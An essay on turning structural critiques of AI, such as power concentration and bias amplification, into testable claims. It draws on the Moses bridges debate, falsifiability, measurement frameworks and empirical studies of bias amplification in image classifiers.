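# Which Structural Critiques of AI Development Have Been Turned into Testable Empirical Claims

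## What structural critiques of AI say and what it takes to test one

A structural critique of artificial intelligence (AI) is an argument that a harm comes from the arrangement of institutions, markets or incentives rather than from one faulty product or person. If a hiring program turns away qualified women, an engineer may find and fix a coding error. A structural critic would expect the next program to go wrong in much the same way, because the program learned from old hiring decisions, employers can choose among only a handful of vendors, and nobody has a duty to audit. This is a prediction, so other people can check it. Researchers have turned some structural critiques of AI into measurable hypotheses, but others are still stated in a way that no observation could contradict.

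### Where the critiques come from

Many of these arguments come from science and technology studies (STS), the study of how society and technology shape each other. According to the sociologists Bijker and Law, the field starts from the observation that most people take their technologies for granted and do not ask how professional, political or economic factors shaped them. STS scholars investigate those factors, usually through close study of a single case such as a reactor, a prison or a bridge.

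Critical data studies examines how organisations collect, own and use data, with attention to power. Its practitioners treat a dataset as the product of many decisions about whom to count and how to categorise them. *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research* (Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren, 2024) repeats an argument from Abeba Birhane and colleagues that machine learning needs data in discrete categories, and that its spread therefore favours sharp distinctions between people and may deepen existing divisions.

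Political economy is the study of how ownership, markets and political power affect one another. Its scholars treat AI primarily as an industry, in which companies trade models and data as commodities and use software to direct warehouse and gig workers. Their work only partly overlaps with the rest of the critical literature. Ericson and colleagues analysed the full text of 300 critical articles on AI and found that the vocabulary of class appeared mostly in a distinct subfield, while the vocabulary of race and gender appeared throughout the collection.

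The critiques fall into three families. The first, about concentration, concerns how much of a market or resource a few owners hold. As Ericson and colleagues state this critique, a small number of mainly American technology companies have consolidated AI research and development, which makes AI the next means of centralising power and wealth. They cite, among others, Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the same institute.

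Critics use "extraction" to mean taking data, labour or natural resources without fair consent or payment. Ericson and colleagues write of a new "global digital colonialism" and cite the social theorists Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who compare corporations' appropriation of data about daily life to the colonial appropriation of land.

Critiques of bias amplification start from the fact that models learn from past data. Ericson and colleagues argue that AI, by inferring the future from that data, strengthens existing power relations and builds them into technical systems, where people may find them harder to fight. "Strengthens" is ambiguous, because a model can perpetuate a disparity just by reproducing it. Bias amplification in the strict sense requires that the model's outputs show a larger disparity between groups than its training data does.

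### The low bridges of Long Island

Scholars debated claims of this kind long before machine learning became an industry. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) argued that technical objects can embody relations of power. His most famous example was the some two hundred low overpasses on the Long Island parkways built by Robert Moses, who directed public works in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. The overpasses have as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. According to Winner, Moses specified that height to keep out twelve-foot buses. Poor and black New Yorkers, who normally used public transit, would then have trouble reaching Jones Beach, his public park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. Winner's evidence came from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*.

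The story contains four claims that each need their own evidence: the bridges were unusually low, Moses meant them to stop buses, they did stop buses, and poor and black families stayed away from the beach as a result.

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, traced the claim about intention to two conversations in Caro's book. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, told Caro of an instruction to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled noticing the bridges while driving and measuring eleven feet at the curb with a yardstick. He said he knew from this what Moses had done, but his measurement is evidence only of the bridges' height, and he inferred the motive. The case for the motive therefore rests on Shapiro's memory, decades after the event, and Joerges could find no earlier source.

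Joerges also disputed the effect. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways, so black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by many routes. Few went to Jones Beach, but Joerges thought they had other reasons to go elsewhere. He quoted a 1951 report in which Moses blamed an 80-cent one-way fare for sending low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island. The biggest problem for Winner's argument was that park authorities throughout the United States barred buses and trucks from parkways. Joerges knew of only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if the bridges had been higher. American engineers also told Joerges that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal for little purpose.

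In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University who had doubted the story, compared the clearances of 20 original bridges, viaducts and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the period. History News Network's *Fact Check* describes the comparison in an excerpt from a *Washington Post* inquiry. Moses's were substantially lower, usually by a foot or more according to Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had been right, but he allowed that aesthetic concerns may also have played a role, as Jacobson (2021) reports in *Pete Buttigieg is right*. The Columbia historian Kenneth Jackson was not persuaded. He told the *Post* that the landscape architect in charge of the bridge designs had attributed the height to cost, and that people could always get to Jones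 Beach by train and bus.

### Why a structural claim needs a baseline

Joerges and Campanella can both be right, because they compared the bridges with different baselines. A baseline is what one would observe if the critique were false, or under the realistic alternative. For the effect on passengers, Joerges imagined high bridges on the same roads and concluded that little would have changed, because the ban would still have kept buses out. Campanella assessed the design against other builders' bridges of the time, which were about a foot higher. Moses may have wanted to exclude people and built bridges that added little to an exclusion already in force. The ban does not make that motive absurd, since a later commissioner could repeal a rule far more easily than raise two hundred overpasses.

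The bridges are in one respect a poor model of a structural critique, because the example depends so heavily on one man's intentions. Another of Winner's examples, the mechanical tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California, fits better. The harvester cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, and only large growers could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner attributed the harm to a long-standing pattern in which public research served large agricultural businesses, and he knew of nobody who thought it was a plot.

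Those numbers are striking, but they don't show how many growers would have left the trade without the harvester. Winner doesn't compare the decline with what happened to small farms growing crops that were still picked by hand. If those farms were disappearing just as fast, the harvester explains much less than the raw decline suggests, whereas their survival would strengthen his case.

Critiques of AI face the same difficulty, and the right baseline depends on the claim. For concentration, it might be the same market some years earlier, or another industry with very high fixed costs. For extraction, it might be the pay and conditions of other work open to the same people. For bias amplification, it is the disparity in the training data, though an employer deciding whether to buy a system may care more about the record of the recruiters it would replace. A system can amplify the bias in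 its data and still treat applicants more evenly than those recruiters did, so researchers who do not name their baseline can reach opposite verdicts from the same results.

### Falsifiability and the escape through auxiliary assumptions

A claim is falsifiable if its holder can say in advance what observation would count against it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who as a young man in Vienna heard Einstein lecture and also studied the psychoanalysis of Freud and Adler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was struck that Einstein's theory had implications that could have turned out false and so refuted it, while the psychoanalysts framed their theories so that cases could only confirm them.

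In practice, scientists never test a hypothesis by itself, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out. They derive a prediction O from a theory T together with auxiliary assumptions A, such as assumptions about instruments and background conditions. If O fails to occur, it follows only that T and A cannot both be true, not which of them to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this problem holist underdetermination. Astronomers faced it in the 1840s, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some astronomers proposed another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

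Blaming an auxiliary assumption can therefore be good science if the new assumption has consequences that someone can check separately, as the assumption of a new planet does. An editor's introduction to Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* reports the philosopher Larry Laudan's view that underdetermination is either true but innocuous or dramatic but false. In other words, scientists can always save a theory, but not every way of saving it is reasonable.

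The claim about the bridges has been defended in both ways. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, two British sociologists, printed a timetable of buses to Jones Beach in 1999. Berry (2015), writing to a mailing list of historians, recalled that they had thought of publishing it alone as the "shortest definitive refutation ever". On the same list, Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, was inclined to think that Caro had been right at first and that buses had since become lower. The change in bus height is a legitimate auxiliary assumption, because old vehicle specifications would confirm or refute it.

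Joerges himself offered a different defence of Winner, which he called an "auxiliary argument". Moses sacrificed whole neighbourhoods to the car, so the bridges could symbolise his politics even if he did not build them to exclude anyone. No measurement can test that claim, because it has become framing, the part of a critique that directs attention or assigns meaning without predicting anything. Winner seems to have been content with this. He told Joerges in an interview that his point was "not explanatory" and concerned political choices, although his essay states as fact what Moses intended and whom the bridges kept away. Joerges was also unwilling to rely on the facts alone. In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), his reply to Woolgar and Cooper, he denied that his case against Winner had been about the accuracy of the story, and granted that his own version could be told differently.

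### From a slogan to a measurement

Before anyone can compare a critique with a baseline, someone has to decide what to measure. Operationalisation means replacing a broad concept with a defined quantity and a procedure for measuring it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, split this work into stages, with a framework that they adapt from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. It has four levels:

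- The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term.
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which connects the term to things that someone can observe.
- The measuring instruments are the procedures and tools that produce the values, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the values themselves.

Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what counts as demeaning. To systematise it, researchers might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then list linguistic patterns to count, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The instrument could be a team of annotators with written guidelines. Researchers also have to choose who annotates, since sociolinguists, members of the groups and crowdworkers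 may each notice different things. The measurement is the count of these patterns in each output.

The framework lets people debate whether a definition captures what they care about separately from whether an instrument measures that definition well. Members of an affected community can debate the definition without knowing how to train a classifier. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, says that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to an instrument, which leaves it unclear how to interpret the numbers. It adds that the framework serves qualitative research as well. This matters for STS, where the case study is the usual method.

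The claim that "AI concentrates power" shows how much the middle steps matter. The background concept includes market power, influence over governments, control of research and the ability to decide who gets a job or a loan. An economist might systematise it as a growing share of model sales in the hands of a few firms. The instrument could then be the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares, and the measurement would be one number a year. A market split equally among four firms scores 2,500, while one in which a single firm has 70% and three others have 10% each scores 5,200. A sociologist of science might mean that companies increasingly choose which questions researchers study, and would count authors' employers and sources of funding. A political scientist might mean regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it should control,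 and would look for evidence in successive drafts of a law and in company lobbying records.

Tests of these hypotheses can give different results. New developers could enter the market and lower the HHI for models while all renting computing power from the same two suppliers. An economist who measured model sales would then find that concentration was falling, while one who measured computing power could find that it was rising, and both sets of figures would be correct.

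## Three views on whether critique should be testable

Scholars who agree that the AI industry causes structural harm still disagree about whether to measure it. Schjøtt, Thylstrup and Ravn convened a panel on critical AI studies at an STS conference in September 2026 and asked contributors what "critical" means in the field's name. One accepted paper analyses 229 AI projects in the Danish public sector, while another proposes to rethink AI through the work of the Brazilian indigenous thinker Ailton Krenak.

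Some scholars hold that critique is a form of interpretation and loses sight of its subject when it is forced into metrics. Others take the critique seriously and therefore test it with counts and audits. A third group, many of them critics of technology themselves, complains that much critique is untested or repeats the industry's own hype. Writers often supply arguments for more than one of these positions.

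### Critique as interpretation

On the interpretive view, a critic shows what a technology means and why a pattern persists regardless of who is involved. *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger 2015), a paper from outside AI research, explains how a pattern can persist in this way, using an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance that a class of 50 will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. She gets it because her exam is the best and the teacher allows only one A. That her exam is original and thoughtful is not enough to explain the grade, because other students' exams may be too.

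Without the curve, fifty students with three possible grades each could receive 3<sup>50</sup> combinations of grades, or about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The curve permits about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> of them, roughly one in 230 million. An explanation that mentions only Mary's talent leaves out the curve, which excluded the rest.

Haslanger's main example, which she takes from the philosophers Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd, concerns a couple named Lisa and Larry. They are equally talented and educated, and neither is prejudiced about gender roles. They have a baby, cannot afford decent childcare, and live where women earn on average 75% of what men earn, so the family loses least if Lisa cuts back or gives up her job. Employers see many women do the same, trust women less to stay, and steer them towards worse-paid work, which gives the next couple the same reason to make that choice. A survey that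 asked Lisa why she left would accurately record a free choice, but Haslanger argues that in her position "quitting is Lisa's only real option". The same explanation covers Mona, who grew up differently and has a different psychology, which is what Haslanger means by calling structural explanations more stable than individual ones.

Haslanger does not discuss measurement, but her example yields testable predictions. Among couples in which the woman earns more, the man should more often be the one who leaves work. Cheap childcare should keep more mothers in their jobs. If mothers left at the same rate regardless of wages and childcare prices, that would count against her explanation. *What is social structural explanation?* (Ross 2021) develops Haslanger's idea in this direction and treats social structure as a causal constraint, a kind of cause. Structural explanation as such does not rule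 out testing, but it does give reason to doubt tests that look only at one person or one hiring program.

The interpretive view has a better argument when the critique is about meaning. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, object to attempts to "operationalize away the core philosophical problems" of AI. They mention experiments in which researchers try to prove that machines can make art by asking people which of two images they prefer. Such an experiment measures a preference between two pictures and ignores the history, materials and discussion that make something a work of art. A defender of measurement could answer that these researchers failed to define their concept, and that a bad definition does not show that a good one is impossible, though nobody has an obvious candidate for art.

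### Three errors in critical method

Offert and Dhaliwal are equally critical of their own side, critical AI studies. They name three errors in the field and include themselves among those who make them. They call each error a casuistry, meaning that a critic inappropriately generalises from particular cases or applies a theory to them.

The benchmark casuistry is reading too much into single samples. Image generators used to draw hands with extra fingers, and many critics treated this glitch as evidence about what such systems are. Newer models draw hands correctly, "all but invalidating the critiques" that relied on the glitch. Single samples are also weak statistical evidence, because a generative model can answer the same prompt differently each time. At the usual 95% confidence level, one failure in one attempt is compatible with any true failure rate from 2.5% to 100%. A critic who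 tries twenty prompts and publishes the funniest answer tells readers even less. Offert and Dhaliwal point out that the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 was already statistical. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. Anyone could check this by running the test many times and averaging the results.

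The black box casuistry comes from old models of computation. In cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback, a black box is a device known only through its inputs and outputs. Critics who think of AI this way assume they can learn how a chatbot works just by prompting it. Their "folk theories" seem to support a critical perspective but have little to do with how engineers built the system. Offert and Dhaliwal concede that nobody can easily tell what a neural network does from its weights. But engineers build new models from older parts and methods, and critics can study that history.

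In the stack casuistry, the critic assumes a simple chain of cause and effect, in which an input passes through fixed layers of technology and a bad output exposes a fault in the underlying structure. Offert and Dhaliwal's example is Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*. They accept that the problems Noble describes are structural, and question only how a critic can conclude this from using a system. Companies constantly show different versions of a product to different users, so a second person who repeats a search may be using a different system. Offert and Dhaliwal prefer to think of AI as pipelines, in which data and models feed into one another and keep changing. This is a better picture of the technology, but they leave it to others to work out how critics should use it.

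Offert and Dhaliwal conclude that "probabilistic systems necessarily require a probabilistic form of critique". They hope that the close reading of complex texts can be a model for the close reading of complex systems, and they do not want the humanities to copy technical benchmarks. Still, repeated sampling is quantitative, and a critic who adopts it has moved some way towards measurement. Offert and Dhaliwal have not moved that far themselves, as they use a few examples to support their claim that single-example experiments dominate humanities critiques of AI.

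### Critics who count

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, and Pratyusha Kalluri, a computer scientist, are structural critics who use quantitative methods. With four colleagues, they examined the old complaint that machine-learning research is presented as neutral but serves particular values. They turned it into a question about which values researchers invoke in their writing to justify their work.

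Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes how a team annotated more than 3,500 sentences from 100 of the most highly cited papers published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The team chose highly cited papers because these "reflect and shape the values" of the field. Two people annotated 40% of the papers so that the team could check whether different readers found the same values. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61, which means they achieved 61% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. The thesis calls this substantial agreement, though it only just qualifies on the scale researchers commonly use.

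*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers. According to Ericson and colleagues' summary, 15% of the papers linked their work to a societal need and 1% discussed potential negative effects. The claim that leading researchers ignore possible harms in print was testable, because it would have been refuted if half the papers had discussed such harms.

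One objection is that researchers write papers to please reviewers and may care about much that they leave out. The thesis treats this as a reason to use the method, since what researchers write to please reviewers shows what the community rewards. The lack of a baseline is a more serious problem. Papers in chemistry or civil engineering may mention harms just as rarely, in which case the finding is about technical writing in general. Ericson and colleagues also conclude that these values lead to a centralisation of power. That claim needs separate evidence, because annotators cannot observe it by reading sentences.

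The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and his colleagues studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or closely related models. Their measure compares the share of people whom every decision-maker wrongly rejects with the share expected if errors were independent. If two employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly reject the same 4%. A larger share would suggest that the same people are losing out repeatedly, and a share of 4% would count against that worry.

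### Criti-hype and the critic who is always right

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". Such a critic believes a company's announcement that its product will transform society and objects only to the transformation. Neither the company nor the critic has checked whether the product works. The hosts of a Vice podcast, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, applied the word to predictions of doom and admitted that their own technology desk often liked this kind of criticism.

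Emotion recognition shows how criti-hype could mislead a legislator. In 2021 Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator from Oregon, worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) objects that regulation based on this fear would support the manufacturers' claim that their products can assess emotions, and would speed up sales in sectors where people have no protection. It contrasts "wishful worries" about a mythical technology with the "actual agonies" that the real one causes. For example, a ban on accurate surveillance of dissidents would not help a job applicant who is denied an interview because of a meaningless score.

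Whether a criticism is criti-hype depends on what a system can do, which needs to be tested and can change over time. Critics who dismissed image generators because they drew extra fingers made the opposite mistake of underrating the technology. Anyone who accuses a critic of repeating hype should therefore cite a test of what the system can do and say when it was run.

In 2024 Vinsel also criticised how researchers choose their topics. Neil Selwyn, an education researcher at Monash University, summarises the argument in *Start Where the Pain Is*, published in Critical Studies of Education & Technology. Vinsel argued that academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology prefer to study new and "barely existing" technologies, partly because these bring citations, book contracts and grants. He wanted them to start with "the pains of ordinary human beings happening right now", such as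 unsafe housing or dirty water, and only then ask what part technology plays. He praised Julia Ticona, who recruited precarious workers in phone shops, petrol stations and convenience stores and slowly learned how mobile phones fitted into their working lives.

Selwyn finds the same fault in education research. Critics have attacked emotion-detecting AI and brain-wave headbands in classrooms, although hardly any schools use them. During the pandemic, many wrote about online exam proctoring, which most universities never adopted. Comparing the number of critical articles on each product with its number of users would test this claim, but Selwyn gives neither figure. Low adoption is also hard to interpret, because early criticism may have kept schools from buying. Selwyn grants that warnings can be valuable, but thinks critics fool themselves if they take credit for the failure of such products.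 Testing whether criticism contributed to those failures would require comparing products that critics attacked with similar products they ignored.

Bruno Latour, a founder of science and technology studies (STS), worried in *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004) that the field's methods could justify almost any conclusion. He quoted a memo in which the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised his party to stress "the lack of scientific certainty" about global warming. Latour had spent years showing how much uncertainty goes into the making of scientific facts, and he feared that his work had helped people make this kind of argument. He was also troubled by how closely conspiracy theories resemble the version of social critique that universities teach. Both begin by disbelieving what people say about their motives, then appeal to hidden powers that always act in the same way.

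Latour described a trick that critics perform in two steps. When people say that a god or a poem moves them, the critic replies that they are projecting their own wishes onto an object that does nothing. When they answer that they are therefore free, the critic replies that class, race or the economy determines what they do. The critic uses the first argument on things he does not believe in and the second on the sciences he trusts, and never applies both to the same thing. Latour wrote that this makes the critic "always right", which is the fault Popper found in psychoanalysis. A critic of AI makes the same mistake if she dismisses a company's safety team as public relations, would have called the lack of one negligence, and cannot say what a sincere effort would look like.

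Latour wanted critics to describe facts together with the people, instruments and institutions that sustain them. "The question was never to get away from facts but closer to them," he wrote, though he did not conclude that critics should take up statistics. In his abstract of the essay, he hoped that describing facts this way would make it possible to offer "public proofs even though facts are no longer indisputable". His estimate that his diagrams summed up 90% of the contemporary critical scene was not based on a count.

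### What 300 articles show

Ericson and colleagues did use counts, but to study where critics discuss class and capitalism. In June 2023 they searched the Scopus database for publications that combine AI with terms such as "feminis\*", "marx\*" and "racis\*". They found 1,212 items, selected 380 by reading titles, abstracts and keywords, and could analyse the full text of 300, about 2.6 million words. An algorithm sorted the articles into six clusters by their vocabulary. Two clusters, with a total of 95 articles, dealt mainly with capital, labour and surveillance. The table shows the average number of times some terms occur per article.

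| Term | The 95 articles | The other 205 |
|---|---|---|
| capitalism, capitalist | 16.05 | 3.71 |
| coloni- | 8.25 | 2.52 |
| gender | 5.60 | 12.69 |
| bias | 3.14 | 14.26 |
| fairness | 1.19 | 6.01 |

Ericson and colleagues acknowledge that part of this contrast follows from the method, since the algorithm formed the clusters from word use. They suggest that scholars of class avoid the word "bias" because it makes a deep injustice look like a glitch an engineer could fix. Printed figures also let readers catch mistakes. According to the article's discussion, words beginning with "patriarch" occur more often in the 95 articles, but its table gives 0.55 per article there and 1.24 elsewhere.

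The team also reviewed the titles and abstracts of the 95 articles and looked more closely at some. They distinguish AI research that adds theories of race, gender or colonialism from what they call "Marxism-as-applied-to-AI". They warn that the technical aim may push the critique aside in the first kind, and that the second may be "lacking in empirical grounding and validation". The second warning comes close to the charge that much critique is untested, though the team considers the Marxist tradition crucially important. But they call this a potential risk, and they counted words and topics, not how many articles make a falsifiable claim or report data that bear on one. To find that share, two readers would have to go through a random sample of articles and note, for each structural claim, whether its author had named an observation that would count against it and whether anyone had looked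 for that observation.

### Where the views part

The interpretive critics are right that measuring can change a claim. Suppose a critic argues that predictive policing entrenches racism, and researchers test whether the software makes equally many errors about black and white residents. The vendor could equalise the errors while the police kept using the software mostly in black neighbourhoods, so the test would cover only part of the critic's claim. People who favour measurement can reply that a written definition makes this narrowing visible, so anyone can propose a wider one.

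Some structures are too large to test in the usual way, as the philosopher Valerie Soon explains in a review, *Social structural explanation*. On a popular account of causation, X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else, would change Y, but nobody can change capitalism and leave everything else as it was. Soon describes Daniel Malinsky's proposal to look for structure in the parameters of a statistical model instead. For Haslanger's couple, one might write q = a + bw + ck, where q is the probability that a mother leaves her job, w is her partner's wage advantage and k is the cost of childcare. The variables w and k describe a family's circumstances. The coefficients b and c describe how strongly those circumstances affect q in a given society, and researchers could compare them between countries or decades. Soon thinks the approach still needs work, but it would measure something closer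 to what structural critics mean.

A second disagreement is over who chooses the measure. Soon cites the philosopher Robin Zheng, who holds that people identify as causes the factors they are prepared to change. For example, an employer will look for the cause of a pay gap in women's choices, while a union will look in the employer's rules. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, mocked this habit as "normative sociology", the study of "what the causes of problems ought to be". His joke does not refute Zheng's view, which is that values determine only which part of an objective causal story people emphasise.

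The choice of what to measure can still determine the conclusion. In the Danish study on Schjøtt and colleagues' panel, procurement documents listed domestic IT companies and public–private partnerships as the official suppliers of public AI. When the researchers examined the underlying cloud services, models and software libraries, they found global platform companies. A ministry that measured only contracts could report a healthy national industry. Testing also depends on access to data. Birhane's team could read published papers without permission, but the records that show how often one vendor's customers all reject the same applicant are mostly in private hands.

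The sharpest dispute is over whether a failed test should count against the wider theory. Suppose researchers find that a set of models reproduces the disparities in its training data without enlarging them. This would refute the claim that those models amplify bias, but not the claim that AI perpetuates inequality, and it seems to have no bearing on the claim that capitalism shapes AI. Soon accepts that social theory needs unifying ideas that "will often exceed the bounds of empirical evidence", but also cites the philosopher Alex Madva's warning that grand theories of society encourage "post hoc rationalisations of unruly data points".

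Probability theory limits such rescues. If a positive result would have made the wider theory more credible, a negative one must make it less credible. For example, someone might give the theory a 60% chance of being true, and expect to find amplification with a probability of 80% if it is true and 50% if it is false. Finding amplification should raise her confidence to about 71%, and finding none should lower it to about 38%. She may object that the theory never predicted amplification so strongly. If she lowers the 80% to 55%, a negative result reduces her confidence by less than three percentage points, but a positive one would have raised it by only about two.

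## Do models amplify the bias in their training data?

Critics often say that AI amplifies social bias as well as reproducing it. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, call bias in AI "not merely a mirror, but an amplifier of human bias". If models only mirrored their training data, developers could fix them by cleaning the data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, partly because they think models exaggerate what they learn.

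They write that studies typically find effects in model outputs "exaggerated relative to the training data and the humans who produced it". This compares the outputs with two baselines, the data and people. A model may show a stronger stereotype than volunteers in a psychology experiment only because its training text was more stereotyped than the volunteers were, in which case it has reproduced the bias in its data without amplifying it. They also argue that users adopt these biases and pass them into later training data, a claim that needs a different kind of evidence.

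### The cooking photographs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the measure of amplification that later researchers built on. They trained a model to say what people in photographs are doing and who is doing it, using about 60,000 images and 212 verbs from a dataset named imSitu. For each verb they calculated the share of women:

b(verb, woman) = images with a woman ÷ (images with a woman + images with a man)

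A verb leans towards women if this share exceeds one half in the training data. Amplification is the share in the model's predictions on new images minus the share in the training data, averaged over all the verbs in the direction each one leans. In the training data women did about 66% of the cooking, and in the predictions they did 84%, so the amplification for cooking was 0.18. (The paper's abstract gives the gap between women and men instead, which grew from about 33 percentage points to 68.)

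Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification averaged five percentage points across all verbs, and fewer than half of the verbs showed any. The average was higher, at 7.2 points, for verbs where one gender appeared in more than 70% of the images. In a second dataset, where the model had to recognise 66 kinds of object, amplification averaged 3.6 points.

### Why a classifier overshoots

Developers usually train a classifier to make as few mistakes as possible, and that goal alone can amplify bias. Suppose a photograph shows only a pair of hands and a frying pan. Two-thirds of the cooks in the training data are women, so the best estimate is a 67% chance that the cook is a woman. But the classifier has to give one answer. If it always answers "woman" for such pictures, it will be right 67% of the time. If it answers "woman" for a random two-thirds of them, it will be right only 56% of the time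 (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). Training for accuracy therefore favours always answering "woman", even though a third of the cooks are men.

Most photographs are more informative than this. If 60% of them show the cook clearly and the other 40% reveal nothing about gender, women will make up 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 100% = 80% of the predicted cooks. Raising the share of women from 66% to 84% in this way would require just over half of the cooking photographs to be uninformative.

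This explanation suits a structural critique because the ordinary incentive to maximise accuracy is enough to cause amplification, even without prejudiced engineers or faulty data. It also predicts that amplification should disappear if a model outputs its estimate, such as "67% woman", or chooses answers in proportion to its estimates.

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) tested how the cut-off for predicting "man" affected measured bias amplification in the object predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released. Men appeared in 71.2% of the images, but the model predicted a man in 75.6%. When Wang and Russakovsky changed only the cut-off so that the two rates matched, measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao's team had designed a remedy that forces predictions to stay near the training ratios, but it reduced amplification only to 0.021. Particular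 objects could still have strong amplification when the average is near zero, but in this dataset most of the average effect came from the choice of cut-off.

### Two directions of influence

The same reanalysis found faults in the 2017 measure. The measure classes ovens as male because men appear in 56% of the images that contain an oven. But the dataset has about two and a half times as many men as women, so men appear with ovens less often than chance would predict. The model associated ovens with women even more strongly than the dataset does, and the measure recorded this increase in bias as a reduction of 0.10.

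The measure also mixed up two kinds of error. A model may see a woman and wrongly conclude that she is painting, or see a paintbrush and wrongly conclude that the person holding it is a woman. Wang and Russakovsky measure these separately:

- From group to task: P(predicted task | group) − P(true task | group)
- From task to group: P(predicted group | task) − P(true group | task)

They count a positive difference as amplification if the group and the task occur together more often than chance, and reverse the sign if less often. For example, suppose 30 of 40 women in a dataset are painting and 10 of 40 men are. If a model predicts that 36 of the women are painting, the share rises from 75% to 90%, an amplification of 15 points from group to task.

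In the original study, men's share of keyboard images rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. This happened because the model predicted "man" too often when there was a keyboard. It predicted keyboards *less* often than it should have in pictures of men. The direction of the error matters because a developer could remove this one completely by not predicting gender, which few applications need. Researchers are still revising the measure. *DPA* (2024), for instance, proposes a directional version based on how accurately a second model can predict the task from the group, or the group from the task.

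Changing the baseline can reverse the result even when the model's outputs stay the same. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns and occupations in sentences. Its amplification from occupation to pronoun was 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 (±0.031) relative to English Wikipedia, and −0.125 relative to American labour statistics. Only Wikipedia was part of the model's training data, so only the 0.037 figure is relevant to the strict claim, and it is barely above zero.

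A finding of no amplification would not show that a system is fair. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, showed almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off that Wang and Russakovsky examined. But at every realistic cut-off, how often it wrongly labelled people as high risk differed greatly between two racial groups. Amplification is measured against the training data, and arrest records are a poor standard if the police arrested people unfairly.

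### When classifiers take the shortcut

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, wanted to know when the effect occurs, so they built datasets whose bias they could control. They took standard collections of small images and randomly divided the categories into a positive and a negative class. They then created two groups, inverted and non-inverted, by inverting positive images at a rate of 1/2 − ε and negative ones at a rate of 1/2 + ε. At ε = 0.3, for example, 80% of the non-inverted images were positive. As in the frying-pan problem, a network that could see only the inversion would do best by predicting "positive" for every non-inverted image.

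The networks consistently amplified bias when the data was partially biased, but not when it was unbiased. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks had learned to detect inversion but could not yet recognise the objects, and then declined. When the team swapped the roles, so that the networks had to predict inversion and the objects defined the groups, the networks reduced the bias early in training. In another experiment, the team blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group. The networks amplified bias when the group picture was more visible and dampened it when the group was hard to see.

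Amplification therefore seems to depend on whether a person's group is easier to recognise than what the system is meant to predict. This may be common, since a photograph usually reveals more about someone's apparent gender than about their job, but Hall's team did not test real social groups. Very small and very large networks amplified more than those in between, and the most accurate network was not the one that amplified least. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. These results are for image classifiers with two classes and two groups.

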